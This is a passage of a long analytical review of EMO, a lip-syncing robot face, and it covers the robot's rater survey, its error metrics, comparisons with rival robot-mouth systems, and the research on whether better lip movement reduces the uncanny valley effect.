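| Landmark baseline | 187 (14.38%) | 136 (19.3%) | 51 (8.6%) |

The other two participants gave their gender as "other", and both chose EMO's method. If everyone had guessed, each method would have received about 433 votes. The team used a chi-squared test to measure how far the counts were from an even split, and found a probability below 0.0001 that chance alone would produce a difference this large. EMO's method came first for every clip, with 54% to 72% of the votes. Careless raters would have pulled all three shares towards a third, so attentive raters may have preferred EMO's method more strongly than the totals show.

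The gap between women and men is 17 percentage points, more than six times its standard error, so it is too large to be chance. Hu and colleagues give the counts but don't discuss the difference. Women and men may have seen different clips, watched with different amounts of attention or looked for different things. Individual votes might settle the question, but the researchers don't list any in the description of their released data. The main result holds for both groups, since women chose EMO's method more than twice as often as the amplitude baseline.

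The participants were also young. Only 21 of the 1,300 were over 45, and two were over 60. The survey provides almost no evidence about older people, although the paper names elder care as a possible use for such robots.

It isn't entirely clear what the raters were judging. The paper's supplement describes the task as choosing the performance that most closely matched the reference video, but the on-screen question was which version's lip movements were most accurate with the audio. Raters who compared each performance with the video were estimating by eye roughly what the latent error measures, which would favour EMO's method because it works by copying such a video. The team included the reference because non-experts had trouble judging a robot's lips without one, and they suggest that future studies try omitting it.

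Survey participants chose only which of three performances was best. None of the three was by a human speaker, so the votes don't measure how close EMO came to natural speech. The comparison also left out rival learned systems and robots with mouth movements designed by hand for each kind of sound, an approach the researchers criticize at length in the paper's introduction. Participants weren't asked whether EMO looked eerie, so the results can't support the paper's suggestion that better lip movement reduces the uncanny valley effect.

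### Why the raters and the latent error disagree

EMO's method came first in both tests, but the runner-up differed. The landmark baseline was well ahead of the amplitude baseline on latent error. The raters preferred amplitude to landmarks, by 301 votes to 187. Amplitude received more votes for 12 of the 13 clips, and the two tied on the other.

This ranking comes only from the 488 people who rejected EMO's method, because those who chose it didn't name a second choice. If those 488 had no preference between the baselines, the chance of such a lopsided vote would be less than one in a million. But the result may depend on the robot, because when Fu and colleagues repeated the comparison on their own robot, raters scored landmarks above amplitude.

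One possible reason is jitter, because the landmark baseline matches each frame separately. A jaw that follows the volume of the voice usually moves more smoothly. The latent error averages over individual frames regardless of their order, so it can't penalize jerky movement itself.

The amplitude baseline also matches the mouth's movements to the loudness of the voice, which people seem to care about. In *Perceptually Accurate 3D Talking Head Generation*, Lee, Oh and colleagues (2025) asked people to choose between two animated heads. One moved its lips at the right time, but the strength of the movements did not match the loudness of the voice. The other matched the loudness but was 100 milliseconds out of sync, and 82.6% of participants preferred it. A robot whose jaw drops on loud syllables and closes in the pauses might also seem convincing, even if its lips never round. The latent-error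 test would count the fixed error in the rest of its mouth in every frame, but a viewer might soon stop noticing it.

Other automatic measures of lip movement have similar problems. *VoiceCraft-Dub* (2025) compared a widely used lip-sync score with the ratings of five people and found only a weak correlation. The raters gave more than 4 out of 5 to many clips that the score marked as poor. Quignon and colleagues also found that existing measures agreed poorly with people's preferences. They combined eight measures to rank programs much more closely to the way people did, but the combination also covers picture quality and head movement.

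Hu and colleagues acknowledge that there is no established measure for robot lips. Among other improvements, they suggest a training loss that better reflects what matters to people. Until such a measure exists, the survey is the better evidence of how EMO looks to people, and the latent error is mainly useful for checking whether the motors follow the target.

### The trouble with "B" and "W"

The paper reports that in words such as "grandma" and "blue", EMO "accurately forms the necessary closed-lip shape". But in Columbia Engineering's announcement, Lipson said the team had "particular difficulties with hard sounds like 'B'" and with puckered sounds such as "W". He added that EMO would probably get better at these sounds "with time and practice".

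The two statements are compatible because the evidence for accurate closure consists of examples. Hu and colleagues show photographs and a video of EMO saying single words, but they don't report how often the lips closed fully. The methods section lists 26 words in six groups, chosen to cover different sounds. Seven begin with /b/, but only "between" contains a /w/. The tongue makes the /t/ in "hat" and "cat", and neither word requires the lips to close, but Hu and colleagues give them as examples of short words ending in /t/ that do.

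Single words are also easier to lip-sync than continuous speech. A robot saying "blue" on its own can start with its lips together. The first ChatGPT passage requires about 13 lip closures in roughly 11 seconds, most of them between other sounds. If each closure lasted three frames, together they would occupy 12% of the passage, so poor closures would have little effect on the average latent error.

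The latent error for EMO's worst frame was 0.054, which makes it unlikely that the robot's mouth was wide open while the target's was shut. When EMO failed to close its lips properly, the gap was therefore probably either narrow or already in the target video. A viewer could notice either kind of gap, but neither would raise the latent error much.

The survey analysis seems to suggest the opposite. Hu and colleagues report that EMO's method did best on clips with a lot of lip closure and rounding, where it won 67.6% of the votes, and less well on clips dominated by open vowels and sounds such as /f/ and /s/, where it won 57.4%. Even if this were right, it wouldn't contradict Lipson, because EMO could struggle with "B" and still beat two baselines that struggled more.

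But the votes don't support the analysis. The first group contains the five clips on which EMO's method scored highest, and the second contains the five on which it scored lowest. The paper's labels don't separate the two groups. Four clips, two in each group, have the same three labels (bilabials, labiodentals and rounded vowels). One clip in the "closures" group has no bilabial label. The highest-scoring clip, "My design is to assist and learn not to feel or be conscious", has only two bilabial sounds, in "my" and "be".

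With 100 votes per clip, the differences between clips could easily be due to chance. A chi-squared test on the 13 results shows that if people had liked EMO's method equally well on every clip, differences at least this large would still occur about 30% of the time. The top five clips would be expected to beat the bottom five by about nine points, and the actual gap was ten. The survey therefore doesn't show which sounds EMO handles best. The team could find out by measuring the gap between the lips at every /b/, /p/ and /m/, and the width and forward reach of the mouth at every /w/, both in the target video and on the robot.

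## Other ways to drive a robot's mouth from speech

EMO's tests compared it only with simple baselines, but other laboratories have built more capable systems. They differ mainly in what the software produces between the sound and the motor commands. EMO's software makes a video of the robot's own face. Other systems use a table of mouth shapes, an animated human face, or a set of numbers that describes facial movement.

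### Formants and tables of mouth shapes

Some older systems estimate the lip shape from the sound of the vowels. The throat and mouth amplify certain frequencies of the voice, called formants, which shift as the jaw, tongue and lips move. The first formant generally rises as the mouth opens, and the second is much higher for "ee" than for "oo". *Speech-driven lip motion generation for tele-operated humanoid robots* (Ishi, Liu and colleagues, 2011) used these two formants to set how far a robot's lips opened while a distant operator spoke through it. The method needed no training and only one adjustment for each speaker. In a pilot experiment, people found its lip motion more natural than motion generated by methods that relied on video of the operator. A later version, described in *Evaluation of a formant-based speech-driven lip motion generation* (Ishi, Liu and colleagues, 2012), also stretched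 the corners of the lips, which made an android's speech look more natural.

Formants are little help with a sound such as /p/, because the voice is silent while the lips are closed. A table of visemes covers such sounds. Strathearn and Ma built a robot mouth that uses one, described in *A Novel Speech to Mouth Articulation System for Realistic Humanoid Robots*. Strathearn explained in BBC Science Focus' *Lip-syncing robot gets one step closer to crossing the uncanny valley* that he posed the mouth for each sound on an animator's chart and saved the positions in a file. Software then matched patterns in the sound wave to the saved positions, and the jaw opened wider for louder speech. Unlike EMO, the mouth also has a silicone tongue, which a wire raises and lowers. Strathearn and Ma report 86.7% lip-synchronization accuracy and a delay of 0.1 seconds. The EMO study reported neither measure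 and instead gave the distance from a target video.

Hu and colleagues accept that rules can produce accurate lip movements, and call methods based on phoneme tables "simple and transparent". They object that someone has to design each movement, that the software has to transcribe speech to time the movements, and that more data doesn't improve the results. The need for transcription matters less for a robot that reads out a chatbot's replies, because the text exists before the sound.

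### Fourteen recorded movements for Chinese

A system from Huazhong University of Science and Technology, published in April 2026, avoids much of the design work by using recordings of people's mouths. According to *Realistic Lip Motion Generation Based on 3D Dynamic Viseme and Coarticulation Modeling*, people repeated sounds such as /b/ in front of an iPhone whose depth camera projects more than 30,000 infrared dots onto the face. Apple's face-tracking software described each moment with 52 blendshapes, numbers that each give the strength of one facial movement, such as opening the jaw. The researchers kept the 27 that concern the lips and jaw, and averaged the repetitions into one standard movement per viseme. The resulting library of 14 movements covers the 21 initials (opening consonants) and 39 finals (the vowel and whatever follows it) of Chinese syllables.

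To speak a sentence, the software first recognizes the words in the audio and their timing. It then splits each syllable into its initial and final, and blends the two recorded movements. For "ba", it goes from the /b/ movement to the "a" movement:

mouth = (1 − *w*) × *V*₁ + *w* × *V*₂

*w* = ((1 − cos πτ) / 2)ᵃ

*V*₁ and *V*₂ are the two recorded movements, and τ runs from 0 at the start of the syllable to 1 at the end. The weight *w* is the second movement's share of the mix. If the exponent *a* is 1, *w* rises smoothly and reaches one half at the middle of the syllable.

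The researchers set *a* to 0.7 and write that this holds the consonant's shape for longer, giving the motors time to close the lips. The formula has the opposite effect. Raising a number between 0 and 1 to the power 0.7 makes it larger, so the second shape takes over sooner:

| Share of the syllable elapsed | *w* with *a* = 1 | *w* with *a* = 0.7 | *w* with *a* = 1.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.04 |
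| 50% | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| 80% | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.87 |

With an exponent of 0.7, the two shapes have equal weight after 42% of the syllable. An exponent of 1.4 would delay that point to 57%. The consonant's sound usually takes up less than a fifth of a Chinese syllable, so its mouth shape outlasts the sound even with 0.7. But leaving the exponent out would give the lips more time than the published setting does. The mistake may be only in the printed formula. If the software applies the exponent to the first shape's weight instead of the second's, the description is correct.

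Syllables with three parts, such as "zuo", go through two blends, first from /z/ to "u" and then from "u" to "o", both with an exponent of 1.

The software sets each of the robot's 14 mouth motors to a weighted sum of the 27 blendshapes, so a smile and a sideways stretch can both move the motor at the left corner. The researchers estimated the weights from recordings of people, then watched the robot talk and corrected the weights by hand. Fixed weights can't represent how the motors affect one another through the skin, an effect that EMO's software can learn from its recordings.

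The tests compared the software's jaw movement with a person's on four sentences of five characters each. The correlation, which is 1 when two movements rise and fall perfectly together, averaged 0.155 for a basic version that joined fixed mouth shapes with straight lines. It rose to 0.489 with the recorded movements and blending, and to 0.595 when the researchers also adjusted the movements to the loudness of the voice and smoothed them. These last two steps also reduced the typical error in jaw opening by 37%.

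The final movements were smoother than the person's, with an average jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) of 1.01 compared with 1.78. The researchers attribute the difference to muscle tremor and noise in the human recordings. Heavy smoothing could also have removed real movements, such as the quick lip closure for a /b/, and the accuracy test can't rule this out because it measured only the jaw. On the sentence full of bilabial sounds, the last two steps raised the correlation by only 0.014. The study did not have viewers rate the robot.

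This approach is easy to correct. If /f/ looks wrong, an engineer can replace one recording or change one weight, while the same correction to EMO might mean retraining a network. The approach should also need little computing power, since looking up and blending 27 numbers should take much less computation than generating a video. However, the researchers report no timings, and recognizing words in live audio requires additional computation.

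EMO's approach works better when the robot's face changes, because the robot can record new movements and retrain without anyone adjusting weights by eye. It also accepts speech in any language, although Wav2Lip sometimes draws the wrong mouth shape. The Huazhong library would need new recordings and a new table for each language, but it looks more practical for a robot that speaks only Chinese and has a face that won't change.

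### From an animated person to a robot

Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SingingBot*, also generate a video before moving the motors, but their video shows a person instead of the robot. The system receives a recording of singing, a portrait and a short description of the desired style. A diffusion program called Hallo3 animates the portrait to sing the song. MediaPipe, a face-tracking program, then measures 52 blendshapes in every frame.

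The researchers wrote the next step by hand. For each blendshape that the robot can reproduce, a function made of straight-line segments determines how far the relevant motors move, and the software adds up the results. The robot, Hobbs, has 29 motors for the face and three for the neck, and rigid links connect the facial motors to a silicone skin. Xu and colleagues chose hand-written functions because they expected a network trained on a limited set of robot recordings to do badly on the wide range of expressions in singing.

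In a survey with 40 valid responses, people gave SingingBot's lip synchronization an average of 3.57 out of 5. A rival method, which used a trained network to convert blendshapes into motor positions, averaged 2.21. This seems to favour the hand-written functions, but the two methods also started from different animations. The rival's blendshapes came from EmoTalk, a program that predicts them from sound without making a realistic video.

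The team's automatic scores separate the two differences. These scores come from a trained network that compares the sound with film of the robot's mouth. A smaller distance and a higher confidence mean a better match:

| Source of the facial movement | Conversion to motor positions | Distance | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallo3 video | Hand-written functions | 11.095 | 2.313 |
| EmoTalk | Hand-written functions | 13.069 | 1.023 |
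| EmoTalk | Learned network | 12.428 | 1.504 |
| EmoTalk | Nearest recorded face | 12.834 | 1.481 |

With the same EmoTalk input, the hand-written functions scored worse on lip synchronization than both alternatives, so SingingBot's better synchronization came from the realistic video. The functions did produce a wider range of emotion than the alternatives, by the team's own measure. Xu and colleagues did not test the Hallo3 video with a learned network, which would be closer to EMO's design and might have scored best.

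Hallo3 ran on a separate server with a data-centre graphics chip, while the robot's small processor handled the conversion. This setup suits a song prepared in advance better than it suits conversation.

### Learned conversions and a study of whole faces

A group led from Tsinghua University used its own robots to test several ways of converting an animated face into motor positions. Its paper, *Automated Synthesis of Facial Mechanisms for Conversational Animatronic Robots*, appeared at the Robotics: Science and Systems conference in July 2026. Most of the paper is about designing hardware with software that takes a single portrait and works out linkages to fit behind that face. The software found a design without colliding parts for 10 of 15 test heads. It took 11.7 minutes for one compact head, while two experienced designers took an average of 22.8 hours.

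Each finished head has 21 facial motors, but only seven move the mouth and jaw: one for each lip, two for each corner and one for the jaw. A network takes in audio from both sides of a conversation and predicts blendshapes for the robot, whether it is speaking or listening. Small separate networks for the eyebrows, eyes, mouth and jaw then convert the blendshapes into motor positions. These smaller networks were trained on 3,000 photographs of the robot, with commands spread evenly over each motor's range, while EMO used 20,000 video frames.

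The separate networks had a distance score of 10.61, where lower is better, compared with 12.68 for one network that handled the whole face. Methods based on landmarks scored 13.74 to 15.59, and the worst of them picked the recorded face with the nearest landmarks. These methods had to draw the animated face and find its landmarks first, so they processed only about six frames a second on the robot's computer. The separate networks could process almost 2,400, though the motors accept only 30 new commands a second. This supports avoiding the drawing step on a small computer, but the group did not test EMO's method.

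The distance score also has a weakness as a measure of timing. *Automated Synthesis of Facial Mechanisms for Conversational Animatronic Robots* explains that the calculation tries several offsets between the sound and the video and keeps the best match. A robot whose lips were always slightly late would therefore score as well as one whose lips were on time.

The group then asked 100 people to rate robots acting out four short dialogues, including scenes based on *Titanic* and *Star Wars*. Participants watched a reference clip and scored the overall performance of five versions out of 10:

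| Version | Range of mean scores |
|---|---|
| Full system | 7.9–8.3 |
| Listener's face stays neutral | 6.4–7.2 |
| Random neck movement | 6.2–6.8 |
| No neck movement | 6.1–6.6 |
| Speaker moves only the mouth | 5.5–6.1 |

The researchers conclude that lip synchronization alone does not explain realism. In support of this, freezing the rest of the speaker's face lowered the score by about two points, even though the mouth still followed the speech. But all five versions used the same method for the lips, so the study does not show how much better or worse lip movement would change the score. Participants also judged a whole performance against a film scene, so expression and head movement mattered more than they would for, say, a robot reading out train times. The study suggests that EMO's mouth movements would make a better impression if its eyebrows, eyes and neck moved too.

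### From sound to motors without a video

Fu and colleagues' system, ROSE, turns sound or written instructions into a series of latent vectors that describe facial movement, then turns those into motor commands. It doesn't generate a human or robot face when the robot talks. ROSE can follow written instructions to smile or look sceptical, which EMO's lip-sync system can't do.

The program that produces the latent vectors starts with random numbers and changes them in small steps. During training, the computer mixes a real movement with noise:

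mixture = (1 − τ) × noise + τ × movement

The network receives the mixture and the matching sound, and learns to predict the difference between the movement and the noise. Suppose one number starts at 0.2 and should end at 1.0. The difference is 0.8, so the program adds 0.2 in each of four equal steps. To keep the lips in time, the network bases each frame on the sound immediately around it. Without this restriction, the distance score for animated faces rose from 6.44 to 7.18.

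A final network converts the latent vectors into commands and keeps them within the motors' limits on position and speed. Like EMO's FAT, it learned from motor babbling, but it used 129,431 frames instead of 20,000. The robot fits 34 actuators, including those for the neck, into a head 19.5 centimetres in size. Cables in flexible sheaths move much of the skin, while rigid parts drive the jaw and the corners of the mouth.

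Fu and colleagues also rebuilt EMO's method on this robot and retrained it on the same 129,431 frames. They tested both systems on two spoken sentences and one sung sentence from a single actor. The scores are latent errors for the mouth region:

| Clip | ROSE | EMO's method, rebuilt | Landmark baseline | Amplitude baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Kids are talking by the door", spoken | 0.0158 | 0.0202 | 0.4520 | 0.6855 |
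| "Dogs are sitting by the door", spoken | 0.0147 | 0.0169 | 0.4034 | 0.8295 |
| "Kids are talking by the door", sung | 0.0171 | 0.0195 | 0.4318 | 0.9016 |

ROSE's error was 22% lower on the first clip, 13% lower on the second and 12% lower on the third. The three clips last about 12 seconds in total, and two of them use the same words, so the lead could be different for other sentences. The result also depends on the synthesized reference video, and Fu and colleagues don't explain how they made it. If it came from ROSE's own motion generator, ROSE had an advantage because the target motion was its own output, but if it came from Wav2Lip, the advantage went to EMO's method.

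The test is better evidence that EMO's method works on another robot. A team with a competing system trained the method on a head with different motors, cables and skin, and its error was still less than a twentieth of the landmark baseline's on every clip. All earlier evidence for the method had come from the laboratory that invented it.

Viewers also preferred ROSE. On a five-point scale for lip synchronization, it averaged 3.78, compared with 3.40 for EMO's method. The gap was larger for emotional resonance, where ROSE averaged 3.36 and EMO's method 2.73, perhaps because ROSE generates movement for the whole face. Fu and colleagues don't say how many people took part or how much their ratings varied, so readers can't tell whether the 0.38-point difference in lip synchronization could be due to chance.

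These viewers gave the landmark baseline a score of 2.05 and the amplitude baseline 1.69, the reverse of their order in EMO's survey. One possible reason is that the landmark baseline picks from recorded faces and had over six times as many to choose from on this robot. With more faces available, successive choices should be more alike, so the mouth should jump less.

Fu and colleagues report that skipping the picture stage raised the robot's frame rate from 15 to 60 frames a second. This would make movement smoother, but the frame rate doesn't determine how long the robot takes to start speaking. The paper also gives conflicting error figures for an older program in a test of copying expressions between human faces. The figure is 0.263 in the text, about the same as ROSE's 0.264, but 0.054 in the table. This discrepancy doesn't affect the robot test, but it is a reason for caution about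 a lead of a few thousandths.

### Faces on screens

A robot with a rendered face needs no skin or facial motors. Its lips can move as fast as the computer can draw them, and a generated video can serve as the face. In *Talk, Render, Act*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) combined a digital face with the body of a Unitree G1, a humanoid robot that can gesture with its arms. The face program works from the reply's audio as it arrives. Over 12 replies, the first image of the face appeared an average of 37.5 milliseconds after the sound began, just under the 45 milliseconds at which television viewers start to notice early sound.

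Twenty people ranked five versions of the robot from 1 (worst) to 5 (best). For naturalness, the version with speech alone averaged 1.10, and adding the face raised the average to 2.10. Versions with gestures ranked higher still, and the full system averaged 4.79. People preferred a talking face to none, but the researchers did not compare it with a silicone face.

The 2012 study by Ishi and colleagues compared an animated face with a physical android. With their formant method, the animated face scored highest for naturalness, ahead of the android. Good lip commands can evidently lose some of their effect when motors and skin carry them out. But on a flat screen, someone standing to one side can't see the lips stick out for a /w/.

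### What a fair comparison would need

The rebuild by Fu and colleagues is the closest so far to a fair test, because all the methods ran on one robot. Scores from different robots depend on the hardware as well as the software. EMO has ten degrees of freedom in its mouth, the Huazhong robot has 14 and the Tsinghua heads have seven. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to run each program on at least two robots, ideally with each program's developers helping to tune it.

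Researchers would also need to give the programs the same sentences from several speakers, with plenty of /b/ and /w/ sounds, and use film of those speakers as the reference, because a synthesized reference favours whichever method resembles the program that made it. Latent errors from separately trained networks aren't on a common scale, so researchers would have to measure the lips themselves, in millimetres. They would also have to measure the delay between the robot receiving a sentence and first moving its lips, and the delay between each sound and its mouth shape.

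Viewers would have to see movements of similar size, because a program could otherwise win just by opening the mouth wider. *On the Role of Lip Articulation in Visual Speech Perception* found that people consistently prefer exaggerated lip movements to weak ones, across different speakers and in both simple outlines and realistic videos. Testing each program with movements of several sizes would show whether its lead depended on size. Including clips of a human speaker would show how far the best robot fell short of a person.

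Much of the material for such a test is available or promised. Columbia has released EMO's code, data and trained model, and the Huazhong group has put its library of mouth movements online. The Tsinghua group says in *Automated Synthesis of Facial Mechanisms for Conversational Animatronic Robots* that it will release its hardware designs, code and data.

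## Whether better lip movement makes a robot less eerie

Lipson and Hu blame much of the eeriness of humanlike robots on their lips. Lipson told Science News Explores that he had considered the skin and the eyes as causes before concluding, "It's the lips." According to Columbia Engineering's announcement, robots often look lifeless or creepy because their lips don't move. Hu says in the announcement, "We are close to crossing the uncanny valley," a proposed dip in people's liking for things that look almost, but not quite, human. Lipson was more cautious, telling The Debrief that EMO was "on the path to crossing" it.

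In a passage of their paper that Nautilus quotes, Hu and colleagues make the more limited claim that complex lip shapes "mitigate some of the risks of the uncanny valley effect". The lab has not published any measurement of how eerie EMO seems, since the 1,300 people in its survey judged only how accurately the lips moved.

Lipson told The Debrief that lip motion is "half of the problem" because people spend half of a conversation looking at the speaker's lips. Even if people looked at lips that much outside noisy rooms, his conclusion wouldn't follow, because how long people look at a feature doesn't determine how much it disturbs them. A brief glance at lifeless eyes might be enough to disturb someone.

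### Mori's curve

Masahiro Mori, then a robotics professor in Tokyo, introduced the idea of the valley in a 1970 essay. In the authorized English translation, *The Uncanny Valley*, Mori (2012) plots affinity, roughly the warmth people feel towards an object, against how human the object seems. Affinity rises at first, from an industrial robot arm, which is low on both measures, to a toy robot, which is higher on both. Just short of full human likeness, it drops below zero, which forms the valley. Mori puts a realistic prosthetic hand there, because someone who shakes it expects living flesh and feels a cold, limp grip. Affinity then rises again to a second peak, where Mori puts a healthy person.

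Mori thought movement made the hills of his uncanny valley curve higher and the valley deeper. His example closest to EMO is a robot shown at the 1970 World Exposition in Osaka, which had 29 pairs of artificial muscles in its face. Its designer considered the speed of its smile crucial, and at half speed the smile looked creepy instead of happy. This partly supports Lipson, since bad timing alone spoiled the expression. But Mori's view implies that a face already in the valley becomes more disturbing when it moves.

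Mori offered these ideas without measurements, and advised designers to aim for the first hill with deliberately nonhuman designs. EMO's design partly follows that advice. According to Science News Explores, the team gives the robot slightly blue-tinged skin so that nobody can mistake it for a person. Crossing the valley in Mori's sense would mean becoming almost indistinguishable from a person, so Hu presumably means only that people will stop finding the robot creepy.

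### What the pooled evidence covers

*Human-Like Robots and the Uncanny Valley* (Mara, Appel and Gnambs, 2022) combined 49 studies in which 3,556 people gave 131 sets of ratings to real robots, shown in person or in pictures and videos. All the studies used the same questionnaire, which scores human likeness and likeability, usually from 1 to 5. People liked more humanlike robots better, up to about three-quarters of the way along the human-likeness scale, where likeability levelled off but didn't fall.

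The lack of a valley doesn't refute Mori, because hardly any of the robots were humanlike enough to be in it. Half of the average scores for human likeness were below 2.61, and almost none exceeded 3.5. A third of the ratings were for NAO, a small plastic humanoid whose mouth doesn't move. NAO was significantly more likeable than the average robot, so a motionless mouth doesn't by itself make a robot creepy. Lipson's claim makes sense only for faces humanlike enough that people expect the lips to move.

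Moving robots scored about 0.35 points higher than static ones for human likeness, but no higher for likeability, and movement didn't change the shape of the curve. The sample had almost no robots in the valley, so it can't show whether movement deepens it, and only 19 of the results came from static robots. Mara and colleagues therefore go too far when they conclude that the data contradict Mori's claim about movement.

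Other ways of measuring the effect haven't settled the question. *A meta-analysis of the uncanny valley's independent and dependent variables* (Diel, Weigelt and MacDorman, 2022) examined 468 studies, 72 of which met its criteria, and reports that researchers still agree on neither the theory nor the methods.

### Why an almost human face might disturb people

One explanation for the eeriness is that the robot's appearance and movement conflict, as when a realistic face has a jaw that flaps like a puppet's. If this is the cause, better lip movement should help.

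Another explanation for the eeriness is that people can't tell whether they are looking at a robot or a person. If so, better lips could make a plainly robotic face more disturbing by making it harder to classify. A third explanation, which the neuroscientist Alexander Diel described to Science News Explores, is that the brain constantly predicts what a face will do and reacts when the prediction fails.

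Honda, Shibano and Yanagisawa (2026), in *A Bayesian framework for the uncanny valley in humanoid robot design*, express all three ideas in one model. A viewer sees something with human likeness *y* and estimates the probability that it is a robot or a human. For each category, the model calculates surprise, which is high when *y* would be unusual for a member of that category:

surprise = −ln p(*y* | category)

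Affinity is the negative of the average surprise, with each category weighted by how probable it seems. In the team's example, a typical robot is at 0 on the scale of human likeness and a typical person is at 10, and viewers have much firmer expectations of people than of robots. Affinity is −2.2 for the typical robot and −1.5 for the typical person, but it drops to −3.8 at a likeness of 6, which is unusual for either a robot or a person.

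A second version of the model scores appearance and movement separately and adds a penalty that grows with the square of the difference between them. The table applies this version's formula to a fairly robotic face (appearance 4) and a very humanlike one (appearance 8), using the same example settings. Numbers closer to zero mean more affinity.

| Human likeness of movement | Affinity, robotic face | Affinity, humanlike face |
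|---|---|---|
| 2 | −4.6 | −9.4 |
| 4 | −4.5 | −7.6 |
| 6 | −5.4 | −5.9 |
| 8 | −7.6 | −4.0 |

Affinity for the humanlike face rises with every improvement in movement. Affinity for the robotic face peaks when its movement is about as humanlike as its appearance, and falls as the movement improves further. So the benefit of EMO's better lip movement would depend on how human the rest of EMO seems, and nobody has published a rating of that.

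These numbers only illustrate how the model works. Honda and colleagues didn't fit the settings to real robots, and the movement score covers the whole robot, not just its lips. They tested the model by showing people still pictures that blended robot and human faces. Blurring the pictures reduced the dip in ratings for the in-between faces, as the model predicted. The model also predicted that making people less certain of what a robot looks like would raise those ratings, but it didn't.

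The part about movement has some support from brain research. CORDIS's *Scientists investigate human reaction to androids* describes a study of 20 people in which Ayse Pinar Saygin and colleagues examined whether the brain's system for understanding actions is tuned to human appearance or to human motion. Honda and colleagues cite the study as part of the evidence that a mismatch between appearance and motion produces a response resembling a prediction error.

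### Lips and voices out of step

The experiment closest to Lipson's claim is in *The effect of onset asynchrony in audio-visual speech and the Uncanny Valley* (Tinwell, Grimshaw and Abdel Nabi, 2015). The researchers showed 113 male students clips of an actor and of Barney, a realistic video-game character from *Half-Life 2*, each saying "the cat sat on the mat" with the sound up to 400 milliseconds early or late. The students rated each clip from 1 (very strange) to 9 (very familiar) and gave a separate score for human likeness.

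| Timing of the sound | Actor, familiarity | Barney, familiarity | Actor, human likeness | Barney, human likeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 ms early | 6.19 | 3.97 | 7.81 | 3.90 |
| 200 ms early | 6.43 | 4.18 | 7.89 | 4.13 |
| In time | 7.00 | 4.59 | 8.35 | 4.55 |
| 200 ms late | 6.76 | 4.47 | 8.15 | 4.35 |
| 400 ms late | 6.34 | 4.06 | 7.83 | 3.96 |

Both faces seemed stranger when the sound and lip movements were out of sync. At an offset of 200 milliseconds, early sound was worse than late sound. This matters for robots because motors and skin that respond slowly delay the lips, so the sound arrives first. At 400 milliseconds, it made no significant difference which came first.

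The effect is too small to fit the idea that lips are the main cause of eeriness. With the sound 400 milliseconds early, Barney scored 3.03 points lower for familiarity than the actor with synchronized sound. Correcting the timing raised his score by 0.62 points, about a fifth of the gap. Even the actor's worst clip scored well above Barney's best.

Lipson could fairly reply that the experiment changed only the timing. Software had generated Barney's mouth shapes from a limited set, so poor shapes may account for some of the remaining gap. Barney's eyes, skin and blank expression may also contribute, and the experiment can't separate these causes. Most of the students were experienced gamers, and some may have rated Barney as familiar because they recognized him.

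Tinwell and colleagues recommend stricter limits on timing errors for virtual characters than for television, but their data don't support this. The errors affected Barney, the virtual character, no more than the actor, and the smallest error they tested was 200 milliseconds, already outside the television limits. EMO's errors are much smaller than that, so the experiment also can't show whether they bother anyone.

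An earlier study, *Uncanny behaviour in survival horror games* (Tinwell, Grimshaw and Williams, 2010), found that the characters with the worst-rated lip synchronization were also the most frightening. This is weaker evidence because horror characters differ in many ways besides lip synchronization.

The sound of the voice matters as well. *The Human Takes It All* found that people considered synthesized voices less eerie and more likeable when they sounded more human. How well the voice suits the face also matters. *Reality Check* (Du, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which a synthetic voice reduced people's affinity for a photorealistic virtual human. It also cites a study suggesting that people may prefer highly realistic voices and movement even when these don't match a character's appearance. The second finding favours EMO, whose lips are more humanlike than its blue skin.

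### When the rest of the face falls behind

In *Asynchrony enhances uncanniness* (2023), Diel, Sato and colleagues tested a case similar to a robot with good lips and a poor upper face. Their experiment, with 64 volunteers in Japan, used Nikola, an android with 35 actuators in its face, along with videos of people and computer-generated faces. Each face smiled or looked angry. In some versions, the upper half moved late, by 250 milliseconds on one side and 500 on the other, or by 500 and 1,000.

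Nikola's smile seemed more uncanny with either delay, by 0.87 standard deviations for the shorter one and 0.67 for the longer one, which are large effects for this kind of study. For the angry expression, the longer delay raised the score by 0.78. So an expression can seem more uncanny when the eyes and eyebrows lag behind, even if the mouth moves on time. Nobody spoke in the videos, though, and people may be more forgiving of an upper face that lags during speech.

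Du and colleagues included speech in their study but mainly studied hand and body gestures. They divided 131 people among four versions of the same virtual character. One had a still face, one had minimal lip movement and blinking, and the other two had a blurred or masked face. The lip movement and blinking made the gestures seem to fit the speech better than the still face did, but didn't make the character more likeable. The researchers attribute this to the simple animation, so better lip movement might have had more effect.

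In their review of earlier work, Du and colleagues also report that viewers tolerate odd movement less in photorealistic characters than in stylized ones, which suggests that lifelike features raise people's standards. They advise against using the most realistic avatars when the movement is unreliable.

### An expressive robot that makes mistakes

The 2026 brain study found a similar drawback in a robot's behaviour. In *Multilevel dynamics of the brain, hormones, mind, and behavior*, Topoglu, Krueger and colleagues had 50 men talk to Pepper, a commercial humanoid that a hidden operator controlled from a script. Drexel University's *An Expressive Robot Has More to Lose When It Makes Mistakes* describes the procedure. Half the men met a Pepper that made eye contact, gestured, nodded and said "uh-huh", while the others met one that spoke the same lines without moving.

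Each man had three sessions with Pepper. They chatted, chose survival items for a desert island and ranked paintings, and Pepper tried to change his choices. Pepper made sense in the first two sessions, but in the third it interrupted, made irrelevant remarks and defended its advice with bad logic.

Trust fell sharply for both versions, and the robot's influence on decisions fell by more than half. But only the expressive robot's errors raised activity in areas at the front of the brain that people use to judge others' intentions. Among men who met that version, those with more oxytocin, a hormone best known for its role in bonding, trusted the robot less and followed its advice less often. The researchers interpret this as wariness. One of them, Ewart de Visser, said that expressiveness raises expectations the robot then fails to meet.

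The evidence for that interpretation is weaker than the quotation suggests. The chain from brain activity to hormone to distrust comes from exploratory analyses. The errors always came in the last session of a visit lasting about two and a half hours, so tiredness could have contributed, although Topoglu and colleagues report small but consistent support from checks that varied the order. In *When expressive humanoid robots are awkward, people become wary* (2026), Ayaz, de Visser and other members of the team acknowledge that they tested only young men and one robot design.

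The study also measured trust, not eeriness, and Pepper's expressiveness didn't come from its lips, so the findings are only indirectly relevant to EMO. If lifelike lips lead people to treat EMO as a social partner, they may react more strongly when its chatbot interrupts or talks nonsense.

### Which prediction has better support

Better lip movement could make EMO seem less eerie by removing a jarring mismatch between its lips and its speech. It could also make EMO eerier by raising expectations that its eyes, head and conversation don't meet. Both effects could occur in the same robot.

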